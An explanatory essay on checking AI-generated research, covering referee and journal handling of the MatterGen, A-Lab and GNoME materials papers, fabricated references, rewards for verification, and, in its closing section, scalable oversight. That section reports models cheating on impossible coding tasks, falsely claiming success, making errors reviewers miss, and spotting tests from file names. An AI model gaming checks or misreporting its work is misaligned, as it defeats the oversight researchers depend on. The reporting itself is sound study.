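People can safely delegate checks that a program can carry out exactly. The clearest case is Lean's check of a formalised proof, though someone still has to compare the formal statement with the question. Checks of arithmetic, units and consistency between numbers are nearly as safe to delegate. In the astrophysics papers that Zubeldia and colleagues used, the coding agent Claude Code found 91% of the planted numerical errors by writing and running short programs. An author can rerun such a program to see whether a reported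 error is real.

AI systems can also make a useful first pass over prose proofs and citations. A journal could send specific objections to the authors before an expert reads the paper, so that the expert spends time only on those the authors dispute. But an expert still has to read what passes. On research problems, untrained OSVERIFY let through 42% of the invalid solutions. For citations, the best system in astrophysics retrieved and read the cited papers but found only 47% of the planted errors.

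For now, people should still make the judgments about missing information, novelty and importance. In a survey of AI tools for every stage of research, Kong and colleagues similarly conclude that AI is most reliable when researchers remain responsible for judgment and interpretation.

Claims about the physical world still have to be tested by experiment. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proof assistant responds within seconds, while an attempt to make a material can take months and produces a result that someone must interpret. The A-Lab's software interpreted its results automatically, and other chemists disputed the findings.

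## How do journals review and correct AI discovery claims?

*Nature* sent both the A-Lab and GNoME papers to referees before publishing them, and other chemists later disputed the A-Lab findings. In January 2025 it published *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, by Zeni and colleagues, which describes Microsoft's AI crystal generator, MatterGen. The journal also released the referees' reports on that paper, so outsiders can see what the referees checked.

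### What referees can inspect

Three referees read the first version of the MatterGen paper, and a fourth joined after the authors revised it. *Peer Review File* (2025) shows that they read it closely. One worked through the mathematics and asked whether an equation was missing a minus sign. Another opened the crystal files and noticed that every crystal was labeled with the lowest possible symmetry. The authors then corrected the labels.

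The third referee cited the critique of the A-Lab and objected that a crystal isn't new just because a database doesn't contain it. In response, the authors wrote software to recognise ordered versions of known disordered compounds, added 117,700 disordered structures from the ICSD to the collection they used to check novelty, and redid their analyses.

These requests improved the paper, but they mostly concerned the method and the examples the authors had picked. None of the referees asked for a chemist's verdict on each crystal in a random sample of MatterGen's output. The two who commented on the code in the second round said they hadn't run it.

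AI systems produce lists too long for any referee to read in full, but checking thirty random entries at an hour each would take about four working days. If none of the thirty had a particular fault, that fault would probably affect less than 10% of the whole list. Four days is a lot to ask of a referee, so an editor could ask the authors to commission the check and submit the results with the paper.

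### The one compound that MatterGen's developers made

MatterGen starts with a random arrangement of atoms and gradually refines the elements, their positions and the unit cell. Users can ask for a property, such as a high bulk modulus (strong resistance to compression). Microsoft said in its announcement, *MatterGen*, that the system's main advantage was "its ability to access the full space of unknown materials".

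The first version of the MatterGen paper reported no laboratory synthesis. The third referee complained about this and said the work was not "outstanding and game-changing enough" for *Nature*. The researchers then attempted four of MatterGen's proposals and made one, TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. They acknowledged that the two metals shared positions instead of occupying separate ones as predicted, but still told the referees that the material was novel and strong evidence that MatterGen could design new materials with chosen properties.

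The fourth referee, who commented on the syntheses, came close to finding a problem. Each oxygen in TaCr₂O₆ has a charge of −2, so the metals must supply +12 in total. If both chromium atoms have their usual charge of +3, tantalum needs +6, which isn't a stable state for it. The researchers answered that some of the chromium was +4. The referee remarked that this was uncommon but didn't pursue it. Chemists had known since 1971 of a similar compound, TaCrO₄, which has equal amounts of the two metals, so their usual charges of +5 for tantalum and +3 for chromium balance the oxygen.

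Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argued that Zeni and colleagues had made a chromium-rich version of TaCrO₄. The unit cells of the two materials differ by 0.03% in one direction and 0.6% in another. The structures look different in the published drawings but become identical when one is rotated by 90°. The known compound was in the collection the developers used to check novelty, and MatterGen's training data contained several ordered versions of it.

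Juelsholt also refitted the team's diffraction pattern. Zeni and colleagues had reported that tantalum filled a third of the metal positions and that leftover chromium oxide made up 2% of the powder by weight. Juelsholt found that tantalum filled 43% of the positions and that chromium oxide made up 10% of the powder.

Juelsholt traced the difference to the original fit, which set the atoms' vibration to zero, a physically impossible value. Vibration weakens the peaks in a diffraction pattern, so a model with motionless atoms predicts peaks that are too strong. The fitting program can compensate by replacing some of the tantalum with chromium, which scatters X-rays less. Juelsholt says that referees should have caught the zero, because checking such values is essential to reviewing any crystal structure.

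Juelsholt's own estimate of the composition is also uncertain, because the team hadn't described its instrument and he had to assume a correction for it. He recommends measuring the sample again. Measuring only the elements in the powder wouldn't settle the dispute, which is about how much of the chromium is in the crystal. Both fits give roughly two chromium atoms for each tantalum atom in the powder as a whole (1.8 in Juelsholt's and 2.1 in the original).

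Juelsholt concedes that nobody had reported the exact composition TaCr₂O₆. But chemists already knew that tantalum and chromium form a continuous series of such oxides, so a new proportion alone is not very significant. He would consider a new member of the series important if it came from an unexplored region or had an especially good property. The MatterGen compound had a measured bulk modulus of 169 gigapascals, below both the target of 200 and the 181 that other researchers had measured for TaCrO₄.

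Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing, and they don't appear to have published a reply. Their answers to the referees contain the best available defence of MatterGen, and one misidentified compound doesn't refute that evidence. In tests that didn't target a particular property, MatterGen had regenerated up to 2,500 ordered and 8,250 disordered structures from the ICSD that were not in its training data.

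Juelsholt's subtitle, "MatterGen predicts compounds from the training dataset", is also broader than his evidence. Among MatterGen's other public predictions, he found no more known compounds except some iron-based oxides, which Zeni and colleagues had already described as probable versions of disordered compounds. But his case against TaCr₂O₆ is strong, and that was the only newly made material in Zeni and colleagues' paper.

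### How long correction took

The table compares the three *Nature* papers. The dates of first criticism are the earliest known, and someone may have objected sooner.

| | GNoME | A-Lab | MatterGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | 29 November 2023 | 29 November 2023 | January 2025 |
| First public criticism | April 2024 | By December 2023, on X | By 21 November 2025, in a talk |
| Critique in a journal | April 2024, *Chemistry of Materials* | Early 2024, *PRX Energy* | 20 April 2026, *Materials Horizons* |
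| Time from paper to journal critique | Between 4 and 5 months | About 3 months | 15 months |
| Formal correction | None known | January 2026 | None known |
| Time from paper to correction | – | About 26 months | – |

The delays came at different stages. Chemistry World reported that Robert Palgrave criticised the A-Lab paper within weeks. Most of the wait in that case came after he and his colleagues published their full analysis, whereas the MatterGen critique was delayed mainly before it reached a journal. Juelsholt presented his criticism at a seminar in Liverpool ten months after the MatterGen paper came out. He submitted the article in February 2026, and *Materials Horizons* reviewed and published it in 67 days.

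*Nature* does not appear to have corrected the GNoME paper by Merchant and colleagues, but that isn't evidence that its claims are right. The A-Lab paper also went uncorrected throughout 2024 and 2025, and that did not vindicate it.

The disputes over "stable", "new" and "useful" in the GNoME paper are partly about what those words should mean, so a journal may regard them as disagreements rather than errors. The case for a correction is stronger for the paper's claim to have expanded the "stable materials known to humanity", because it treats predicted crystals as known materials.

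### Why critiques appear elsewhere

All three critiques came out in specialist journals, so a reader who opens one of the original papers may never see them. There is no public record of whether the critics tried *Nature* first. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* describes the debate over such systems as "substantive but scattered", because researchers have tested each system against a different partial set of known materials.

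*Nature* sometimes publishes criticism of its own papers. In June 2026 it published a peer-reviewed critique by the physicist Henry Legg of Microsoft's February 2025 paper on quantum computing. Reuters' *Microsoft's quantum computing technology called into question, again* (2026) reports that Legg found the company's software gave inconsistent results, and that Microsoft defended its work in a formal reply in the same journal. The critique appeared 16 months after the paper, about as long as the MatterGen critique took, but both sides appeared where readers of the original paper are most likely to look.

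Journals have reasons to prefer the claim to the critique. Striking papers attract readers and citations, while corrections take up editors' time and suggest that the original review missed something. The third MatterGen referee's remark shows how the preference for striking work can affect a paper's content. The referee reasonably wanted experimental evidence, but MatterGen added its synthesis under pressure to be "game-changing", and that synthesis turned out to be the paper's weakest part.

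Editors can fairly reply that they can't change a paper whenever someone objects, because critics make mistakes too. They have to hear from the authors and find referees who can judge the new evidence. For the A-Lab correction, *Nature* had outside reviewers assess the authors' new analysis of the diffraction patterns, and the notice by Szymanski and colleagues thanks those reviewers and the people who raised the concerns. The process was slow, but its result was more precise than a retraction because it separated the compounds that the new fits supported from the four that remained inconclusive.

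That explains the delay over the diffraction data better than the delay over the word "novel", because checking whether a compound was already in the literature did not require refitting a diffraction pattern. Journals can also warn readers while they investigate. Reuters reports that editors at *Nature* and *Science* had attached alerts to two earlier papers on Microsoft's quantum research.

When a correction does appear, it probably reaches fewer people than the claim did. *Nature* updated the A-Lab article, so new readers see the corrected version, but someone who read about the 41 new materials in 2023 has no reason to open the article again.

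### Fabricated references

A rise in unreliable submissions leaves editors less time for disputes over individual papers. One sign of this rise is the number of papers that cite publications that don't exist. Language models can produce such references, with plausible titles and the names of real researchers.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues searched for fabricated references in about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method, which the team published in *The Lancet*. Software looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record with the cited title. If they didn't match, it filtered out likely false alarms and searched four databases for the title. The team counted a reference as fabricated only if none of the databases contained it.

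| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The share of affected papers rose about tenfold. The total is still small, at 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or one in 24,000. The system's precision was 91%, so about 360 of these may be false alarms. But the papers contained another 29 million references that the team did not verify, and some of those may be fabricated too.

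Most affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, which doesn't prove that their findings are false. In the worst example CIDRAP describes, a 2025 paper on a type of urinary surgery, 60% of the 30 references the team could check didn't exist. The researchers also found signs of paper mills. The rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the new language models would have started to appear, but the team says more paper-mill activity and changes in the database's journal coverage may also have contributed.

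Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) mentions a much larger estimate by *Nature*'s news team, that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid AI-generated references. At the audit's rate of one in 458, it would take about 4.6 million publications to produce even 10,000 affected papers. The news team may have used a broader definition, or included fields with higher rates than biomedicine.

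arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, has responded to the volume of submissions by accepting less. In October 2025 it announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. That reduces the work of arXiv's moderators, but it relies on referees elsewhere who face the same flood. It also doesn't apply to ordinary research papers.

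According to *AI in scientific publishing*, a July 2026 editorial in Science, publishers who want to protect the scientific record need people to check AI-generated papers rigorously. The editorial says this has created bottlenecks and made publishing slower and more expensive, although AI's promoters promise work that is faster, better and cheaper.

Software did most of the checking in the reference audit, so journals may be able to avoid some of that expense. But a program that flags cited titles it can't find won't detect a physically impossible result, such as a crystal whose atoms don't vibrate.

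### Reforms and the evidence for them

Critics have benefited most clearly from open data. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the A-Lab's measurements from plots, while Juelsholt could download MatterGen's diffraction pattern and the fitting settings file, where he found the zeros. He had opened the repository by 24 March 2025, about two months after the paper appeared. A journal published his critique 13 months after that date, so open data doesn't guarantee a quick correction.

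*Nature* published the referee reports for MatterGen, which show that a referee had questioned the compound's charges. Someone who read only the paper might not have guessed this. *Materials Horizons* lets authors choose whether to publish their review history. Open reports make it easier to find out what went wrong, but these cases can't show whether publishing them makes referees more careful.

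The A-Lab case is a good model for versioned corrections. *Nature* published an annotated copy of the article and marked the changes to the supplementary files, so readers can see which claims the team withdrew. Corrections can happen much faster in online repositories, where OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts within a day. But OpenAI accepted that those manuscripts contained an error, while the A-Lab team still defends most of its results.

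None of the three materials papers seems to have faced a required audit of a random sample. The closest check that journals could adopt now is reference screening. Topaz and his colleagues want publishers to screen references before peer review, check older papers too, and correct or retract those whose conclusions depend on fabricated sources. At the early 2026 rate, a journal with 10,000 submissions would receive about 36 papers with fabricated references. If 91% of flagged papers did contain them, editors would need to examine about 40 papers, which is manageable. However, the team tested the software on published papers, so the test can't show whether screening would deter people from submitting fabricated references.

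Registered checks would commit authors to a test before they know the result. Some journals already accept a study based on its plan. CASP's blind tests of protein structure prediction follow the same principle, and they have both exposed weak methods and confirmed AlphaFold's success.

A team like MatterGen's could register the compounds it intends to make, the closest known relatives of each, and the measurements that would count as success. A search for relatives of TaCr₂O₆ might well have found TaCrO₄ before synthesis, because that compound was already in the team's reference collection.

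## Who is paid and credited for checking?

Journals can ask for audits and registered tests, but someone has to do them. In the disputes over AI-generated materials, no journal or developer appears to have commissioned the critics. Chemistry World reports that the A-Lab critique grew out of Robert Palgrave's posts on X, and that he and Leslie Schoop first released it as a preprint. Members of Schoop's group shared the work and the authorship. Cheetham and Seshadri, both senior chemists, audited GNoME with help from colleagues, and Juelsholt was the sole author of his critique of MatterGen.

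These critics got journal papers and some press coverage for their work. But they did the checks only because they had the right expertise, noticed a problem and had time to pursue it. If no such person reads a doubtful claim, it may go unchallenged for years.

### What a claim, a confirmation and a refutation earn

| Result | What the researcher gains | What the researcher risks |
|---|---|---|
| New claim | Priority, citations and perhaps a paper in a leading journal | A correction, which may take years to appear |
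| Confirmation of someone else's claim | Often a minor paper or none, since the credit stays with the first claimant | Months of work with little to show for it |
| Refutation of someone else's claim | A paper, often in a specialist journal, and a reputation for rigour | A long dispute with colleagues who may later judge the critic's own work |

Citation data from the social sciences suggest that researchers lose little credit when their claims are wrong. In 2021 the economists Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared published studies that other teams had tried to repeat. The studies that failed to replicate had been cited more than those that succeeded, and the gap remained after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations of the failed studies acknowledged the failure. This doesn't show that errors themselves attract citations, because surprising claims may both be cited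 more and be less likely to hold up.

Hiring also rewards researchers for making claims. Baker writes in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that hiring, tenure and prize committees judge a paper by its journal's prestige and its author by the paper. Under this system, checking helps a researcher's career only if the check is published as a paper.

Suppose a thorough check takes three months, one claim in ten has a serious error, and journals publish refutations but not confirmations. Someone who checks claims at random will average one publishable result every two and a half years. In that time, a colleague who produces a new claim every three months will have ten papers. The checker can improve the odds by choosing claims that already look wrong. That is sensible, but it means published critiques don't reliably show how common errors are. And because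 only refutations are published, checkers get the least credit in the fields with the most reliable work.

### The hours that referees give away

Referees do most of the routine checking, and journals rarely pay them. Balazs Aczel, Barnabas Szaszi and Alex Holcombe estimated in 2021 that researchers had spent more than 100 million hours on peer review in 2020. They multiplied the estimated number of reviews that the year's published and rejected papers had received by about six hours per review. At 1,800 working hours a year, 100 million hours is full-time work for about 55,000 people.

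The total is rough, because journals don't publish complete records of rejected papers and the six-hour figure is self-reported by reviewers. Calling the work "unpaid" is slightly misleading, because many academics review during salaried hours. Their universities are then paying for a service that publishers receive free.

Some referees now have AI write their reviews. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. A referee who gets no pay and no public credit has little to lose by doing this, though the figure doesn't prove that overwork was the cause.

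### Cohn's technical debt

Programmers call a shortcut "technical debt" if it saves time now but leaves someone to clean up the code later. Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, applies the term to proofs in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026). The essay appeared on Terence Tao's blog a week after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result.

Cohn describes open problems as part of an informal bargain. Mathematicians publish lists of them to suggest fruitful lines of work, even though a rival may get to the answer first. In exchange, whoever solves a problem tries to help others understand the solution and poses new problems when possible. Cohn spent years on a problem that Maryna Viazovska solved, and her solution won her a Fields Medal. He would have liked to solve it himself, but he calls her solution a net win for everyone, including him, because it opened up work he could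 contribute to.

Cohn thinks AI solutions often break this bargain because current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. Their proofs may be correct and contain new ideas, but they are often cryptic and full of unnecessary calculation. Human proofs go through a similar stage, but mathematicians usually clean them up before publishing. With an AI proof, that work can fall to the reader, who gets less credit for polishing a discovery than the discoverer gets for announcing it. Cohn expects these norms to change, perhaps quickly.

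A Lean proof can settle whether a theorem is true, but it wouldn't give mathematicians the understanding they lack. People can also produce proofs that others don't understand, and Cohn gives the example of Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, which other mathematicians have never been able to absorb. Even if it is valid, Cohn says, it hasn't had the impact one would hope for.

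Someone using AI can also collect the reward for a job while leaving most of it undone. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis gives the example of Math Inc, a company that used AI to formalise a theorem worthy of a Fields Medal. The company took the credit for being first, but its code still needed rewriting before others could build on it, and nobody wins recognition for rewriting a formalisation that already exists.

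In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call OpenAI's October release "industrial pollution". In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and using it. DeMillo and Lipton now add that posting a result is not the same as submitting it to that process, and that human attention is too scarce to sort hundreds of manuscripts at once.

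The comparison with pollution fits in one respect, since OpenAI leaves the reading to other people. But people can ignore a folder on GitHub, unlike dirty air. The work is hardest to avoid for someone already working on one of the 372 families of results, who has to find out whether the problem is still open.

### Are open problems running out?

In a passage quoted by Willison, Tao raises a related worry that AI companies are using up good open problems in a "non-renewable fashion". Baker quotes his reasoning that mathematicians mostly pose problems because the attempts to solve them develop the field, and that an early AI solution with no explanation can cut those attempts short.

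Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* describes how a young mathematician named Stadlmann published a proof about the gaps between prime numbers, and within days several AI companies announced numerically stronger results. Tao was relieved that Stadlmann had published first. If the companies had been a little faster, she might have lost much of the credit for her work.

Tao fears that such races will make researchers secretive, and this may already be happening. *Nhà toán học hàng đầu phải giấu ý tưởng*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, reports that some researchers have begun to share fewer ideas because a colleague could use AI to finish the work and publish first. The article gives no numbers, so it is weak evidence of how common this is.

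Other mathematicians doubt that problems are so scarce. Baker has dozens of problems in his notebooks that public models can't solve, and he thinks he could easily write harder ones. András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should preserve the human ability to understand the subject rather than keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

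But a problem that suits Baker may not suit a student. Leslie Ann Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, says in *Mathematics and AI* (2026) that it has become very difficult, and probably impossible, to find suitable problems for doctoral students, because next month's model may do four years of their work in minutes. She notes that people with tenure can keep trying to understand mathematics regardless. People with less job security therefore risk more by spending a year on someone else's proof.

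### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) makes human authors solely responsible for the correctness of their arguments and for complete citations, even when they used AI. It also reserves credit for humans. It says authors should make reviewing easier by disclosing their tools, giving precise references and supplying formal proofs where feasible. The declaration grew out of a September 2025 conference in the Netherlands. A working group published it in June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it.

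More than 3,300 people had endorsed the declaration by the end of July, according to *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, a Silicon Reckoner post by Michael Harris, who helped write the declaration. Two prominent mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Thomas Hales, declined to sign, partly because of the rule on authorship. Gowers imagines an AI system that finds a problem in the literature, solves it and formalises the solution. He argues that no human would then have anything to take credit or responsibility for. OpenAI takes a similar view on credit, saying that claiming human authorship of a fully AI-generated proof would be misleading.

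Harris replies that authorship is a social convention, so mathematicians have to choose a rule and can't deduce one. He compares an AI system to the chemical tank that leaked at Bhopal. Nobody proposed blaming the tank in the decades that courts spent deciding who was responsible.

Credit and responsibility could also go to different parties. A paper could credit the model that found a proof and name a person or company responsible for any errors. That would meet Gowers's objection about credit and give readers somebody to contact.

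The declaration asks authors to lighten the load on reviewers, but it doesn't propose paying reviewers or counting their work towards promotion. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, complains that none of the declaration's recommendations would stop a growing number of AI proofs from diluting the credit for human work.

### Five ways to reward checking

| Remedy | Who would pay | What it would reward | How people could game it |
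|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-funded verification | AI companies | Time spent checking or explaining results | Choosing friendly checkers or easy results |
| Replication funds | Governments and foundations | A completed check, whatever it finds | Repeating studies that are cheap and safe |
| Authorship, jobs and prizes | Journals, universities and learned societies | Recognised work on someone else's result | Rushing to be first and leaving a mess |
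| Error bounties | Universities, funders or developers | Each confirmed error | Filing large numbers of trivial or machine-written reports |
| Submission limits | Authors, who lose chances to submit | Choosing one's best work | Submitting under colleagues' names |

OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences. According to Techno-Science, it also plans meetings to evaluate the October manuscripts. Such events reward people for explaining results, but they don't necessarily pay anyone to read a proof line by line.

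Finding specialists willing to check the 722 manuscripts would probably be harder than finding the money to pay them. At the pace of the First Proof referees, the checking would take about 1,100 working days and cost $1.1 million at $1,000 a day. At three months per manuscript and $150,000 a year, it would cost about $27 million. Goldberg calls checking correctness boring and says she has no plans to become a "line-checker for AI proofs", though she thinks extracting their ideas is worthwhile. The Association for Human Mathematics points out that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done", as TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?* reports.

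A company that picks and pays its own checkers creates a conflict of interest. It could instead pay into a fund that an independent body runs, with the checkers free to publish whatever they find.

Replication funds already exist. In 2016 the Dutch research council, NWO, set aside €3 million over three years for repeating earlier studies. Such a fund corrects the imbalance in the earlier example by paying for the nine confirmations as well as the one refutation. A funder can limit gaming by choosing the claims itself, some of them at random.

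Mathematics has a good precedent for crediting checking. Hales led a project to formalise his proof of the Kepler conjecture, and the resulting 2017 paper had 22 authors. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want mathematicians to use AI to repair and formalise the existing literature. They also want universities to hire on the strength of talks, discussion and mentoring as well as papers. Hiring this way would help people who understand other people's results deeply, but it takes far longer than counting publications. Goldberg, who favours a similar change, says her department gets many hundreds of applications for each faculty position and can't interview everyone. She suggests limiting the number of papers each candidate can submit.

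Bounties for finding errors have worked on a small scale. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has long paid $2.56 to the first person to find each error in his books. A larger scheme, ERROR, began at the University of Bern in 2024. It pays reviewers up to 1,000 Swiss francs to examine an influential paper, and up to 2,500 more if they find serious errors. Authors who agree to take part receive 250 francs, and another 250 if the reviewers find only minor errors or none. Because authors must agree, those who suspect a problem in their own work can decline.

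An open bounty for errors in AI-generated science would also let anyone with a language model send in hundreds of plausible reports, which somebody would have to check. When people examined one AI checker's objections to 60 papers, only about a quarter of the objections were both correct and substantive. Charging a small deposit for each report, refundable if the error is real, would discourage guessing.

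Funders have tried submission limits too. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has accepted no more than six applications a year from any one lead researcher, after some had used AI to submit very large numbers. A journal or preprint server could set a similar limit, and arXiv has already restricted submissions in a different way with its rule on review articles. But such limits don't apply to a company that publishes in its own repository, as OpenAI did.

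Goldberg would have journals refuse any paper whose authors say that AI made major contributions. She admits that this would encourage authors to lie about AI's role. Baker sees editors moving towards judging the mathematics regardless of how much of it came from AI. Authors would then have no reason to lie to a journal, but hiring committees would still have to work out what the authors did themselves.

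### The case for releasing everything

Goldberg thinks journals have no capacity to referee a flood of AI papers, but she argues that companies should still post their theorems online with Lean proofs, because the community "doesn't need to be coddled" and gains nothing from not knowing the truth. She proposes a separate section of arXiv for these results, where people could add commentary, clearer explanations and alternative proofs. This would give contributors a public record of work that currently earns them little.

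Kiến Thức reports that Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, worries that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep important discoveries to themselves. A student might then spend years on a problem that a company had already solved.

The argument is strongest for results with Lean proofs, since a reader who only needs to know that a theorem is true has little left to check beyond its statement. Without a Lean proof, each new reader has to check the result again, as Ma says of scientific papers in general. If 20 people each spend a week on the same manuscript, that takes 20 weeks of work, when the developer could have paid one specialist for a month and published the report. Goldberg's own proposal would require a Lean proof for every entry, but more than half of the main results in OpenAI's October release didn't have one.

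## What do these disputes teach about overseeing AI that surpasses its overseers?

Paying people to check AI-generated work helps only if they can judge it. Number theorists who can't yet follow the proof of the Riemann hypothesis can at least rely on Lean to check it, but most fields have nothing like Lean. People in those fields may have to decide whether to trust work they could not have produced and cannot fully evaluate. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to help with this.

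The problem is most pressing in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which people use each generation of AI agents to study the next and estimate how likely it is to be safe. If the estimate is good enough, the new agents then assess their own successors. People do a smaller share of the research each time, so a mistake they miss early can affect every later assessment.

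### What carries over from crystals and proofs

An AI system can meet the objective its developers set and still fail because that objective omits something experts know. GNoME searched for crystals with low calculated energy, but the calculation didn't account for the tendency of similar metals to mix. Alignment researchers can't safely deploy a powerful model to see whether it causes a catastrophe, so they measure substitutes, such as its score on an honesty test. Bowkis and colleagues describe judging what such scores imply as a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", one that has no clear criteria for success and that humans judge in systematically flawed ways.

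An AI system's own filter isn't independent evidence either. Among the answers that passed Aletheia's filter and that people could mark, fewer than a third were correct. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argue that people would need an independent check even if AI became more accurate than any scientist. Past accuracy doesn't guarantee that a system will stay accurate in a new field or that it pursues human ends. They also want scientists to keep practising their skills so that the scientific community can still challenge results and provide this check.

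The disputes also showed that a few experts can expose a fault in thousands of items. Cheetham and Seshadri noticed some odd actinium compounds and then counted 6,754 of them by computer. A similar approach could work for AI-run research. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which would let the model detect that it is being tested. Once one reviewer notices this, a search can find every file with a revealing name. But human researchers rarely make that mistake, so reviewers may not think to look for it.

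### Accidental and strategic errors

GNoME put hafnium and zirconium on separate positions because of the way its program swapped elements, and nobody had trained it to persuade a chemist. Such errors are accidental, whereas an error is strategic if a system chooses or hides it because it expects checkers to miss it. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* starts with how people would evaluate research from AI systems that aren't working against them, which is already difficult.

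Errors can become harder to catch even if the system doesn't intend to deceive. Suppose a model gives 1,000 wrong answers and a reviewer catches 990. Training the model on the reviewer's approval then discourages those 990 and rewards the other ten. The model may make fewer mistakes overall, but the reviewer will catch a smaller share of them (a lower invalid-rejection rate) despite being as careful as before.

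In a 2024 experiment, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found this effect in language models. Training a model on human feedback made people more likely to accept its wrong answers, by about 24% for reading comprehension and 18% for programming, but didn't make it better at the tasks. The people had only a few minutes per question, so more careful reviewers might have done better.

Models also sometimes misrepresent their work when they can't complete a task. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. The testers could recognise these claims as false because they knew the tasks were impossible, but nobody would know in advance whether an open research question could be answered.

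Chemists can also test a claim about a crystal by trying to make it, which can settle a lot if they succeed but may settle little if they fail. Bowkis and colleagues point out that scientists have often corrected their mistakes through repeated testing. For example, physicists gave up the idea that light travels through an "aether" after experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity undermined it. Alignment researchers can't safely rely on this process, because they might discover their mistake only after deploying a dangerous system.

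A wrong entry in GNoME's list does little harm while it waits for a chemist to check it, but an AI agent with access to computers may act before anyone reviews its work. Still, a wrong label from AlphaMissense could harm a patient, and researchers can watch weaker AI models misbehave in contained experiments. They then have to judge whether the results apply to a stronger model, which is another fuzzy task.

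### Why a random audit can miss rare errors

Random audits work well for estimating how common errors are, as the confidence bounds for GNoME's list showed, but they are much worse at finding a few serious errors.

Suppose experts audit 100 of an AI system's 10,000 outputs at random. If 5% of the outputs are bad, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad output is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. If only five outputs are bad, each has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of including at least one falls to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

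| Bad outputs among 10,000 | Chance that an audit of 100 includes at least one | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.4% | About 60 |
| 50 | 39% | About 580 |
| 5 | 5% | About 4,500 |
| 1 | 1% | 9,500 |

Someone using a list of crystals can tolerate five bad entries in 10,000, but even one bad change to the software that runs a power grid may be unacceptable.

Random selection offers some protection against strategic errors. If the auditors draw their sample after the system has finished its work, the system can't behave well only in the cases they will examine. But random selection doesn't help when the auditors fail to recognise a bad output. If they have only a one-in-five chance of recognising each one, even an audit of all 10,000 outputs would miss all five bad ones about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%).

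### Debate, decomposition and sandwiching

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Proponents hope that a false answer is hard to defend, because the opponent needs to expose only one flaw and the judge needs to understand only that flaw.

Task decomposition breaks a problem into parts small enough for people to check. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano took this idea to its limit in a thought experiment called HCH, in which a person answers a question by giving smaller questions to helpers, who do the same until each question is simple enough to answer immediately.

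Small errors can add up in such a scheme. If someone checks a 64-page argument one page at a time and has a 1% chance of misjudging each page, the chance of at least one wrong verdict is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. The argument can also be wrong even if each page is right on its own, for example because two pages use the same word in different senses.

Sandwiching tests these methods before anyone has to depend on them. Researchers choose a task on which an AI model is more capable than non-experts but experts can still judge the answers. The non-experts do the task with the model's help, and the researchers compare their answers with the experts'. If the two groups do equally well, the method might also work on tasks for which no experts exist.

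In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, the judges lacked information rather than expertise. They judged answers to questions about stories they could not read, after two language models with access to the text had debated those answers. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who judged without the debate.

In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues had people with strong mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judge factual claims after either a debate between two AI advisers or a conversation with one. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% overall, but by 15% for the mainstream judges and only 5% for the sceptics. Debate therefore helped less when judges' existing beliefs were more likely to be wrong, which could be a serious weakness if overseers share a false assumption.

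Joshua Engels and colleagues, also in 2025, studied how oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. They had language models of different strengths play four games that imitate oversight, then used the results to model a chain in which each trusted model oversees a stronger one. At a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess, where the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores, oversight succeeded in an estimated 52% of cases in the debate game. The estimate was only 10% when the overseer had to find a hidden flaw in computer code. These figures are extrapolated from games, so the ranking of the games is more informative than the exact rates.

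The best 2026 evidence for decomposition comes from checking proofs. OSVERIFY splits a solution into passages and then judges specific objections. It rejected 58% of invalid answers to research problems and let the other 42% through, while repeated votes on the whole solution rejected only 36%. Nie and colleagues deliberately used a model that couldn't reliably solve the problems itself, so the test resembles real oversight.

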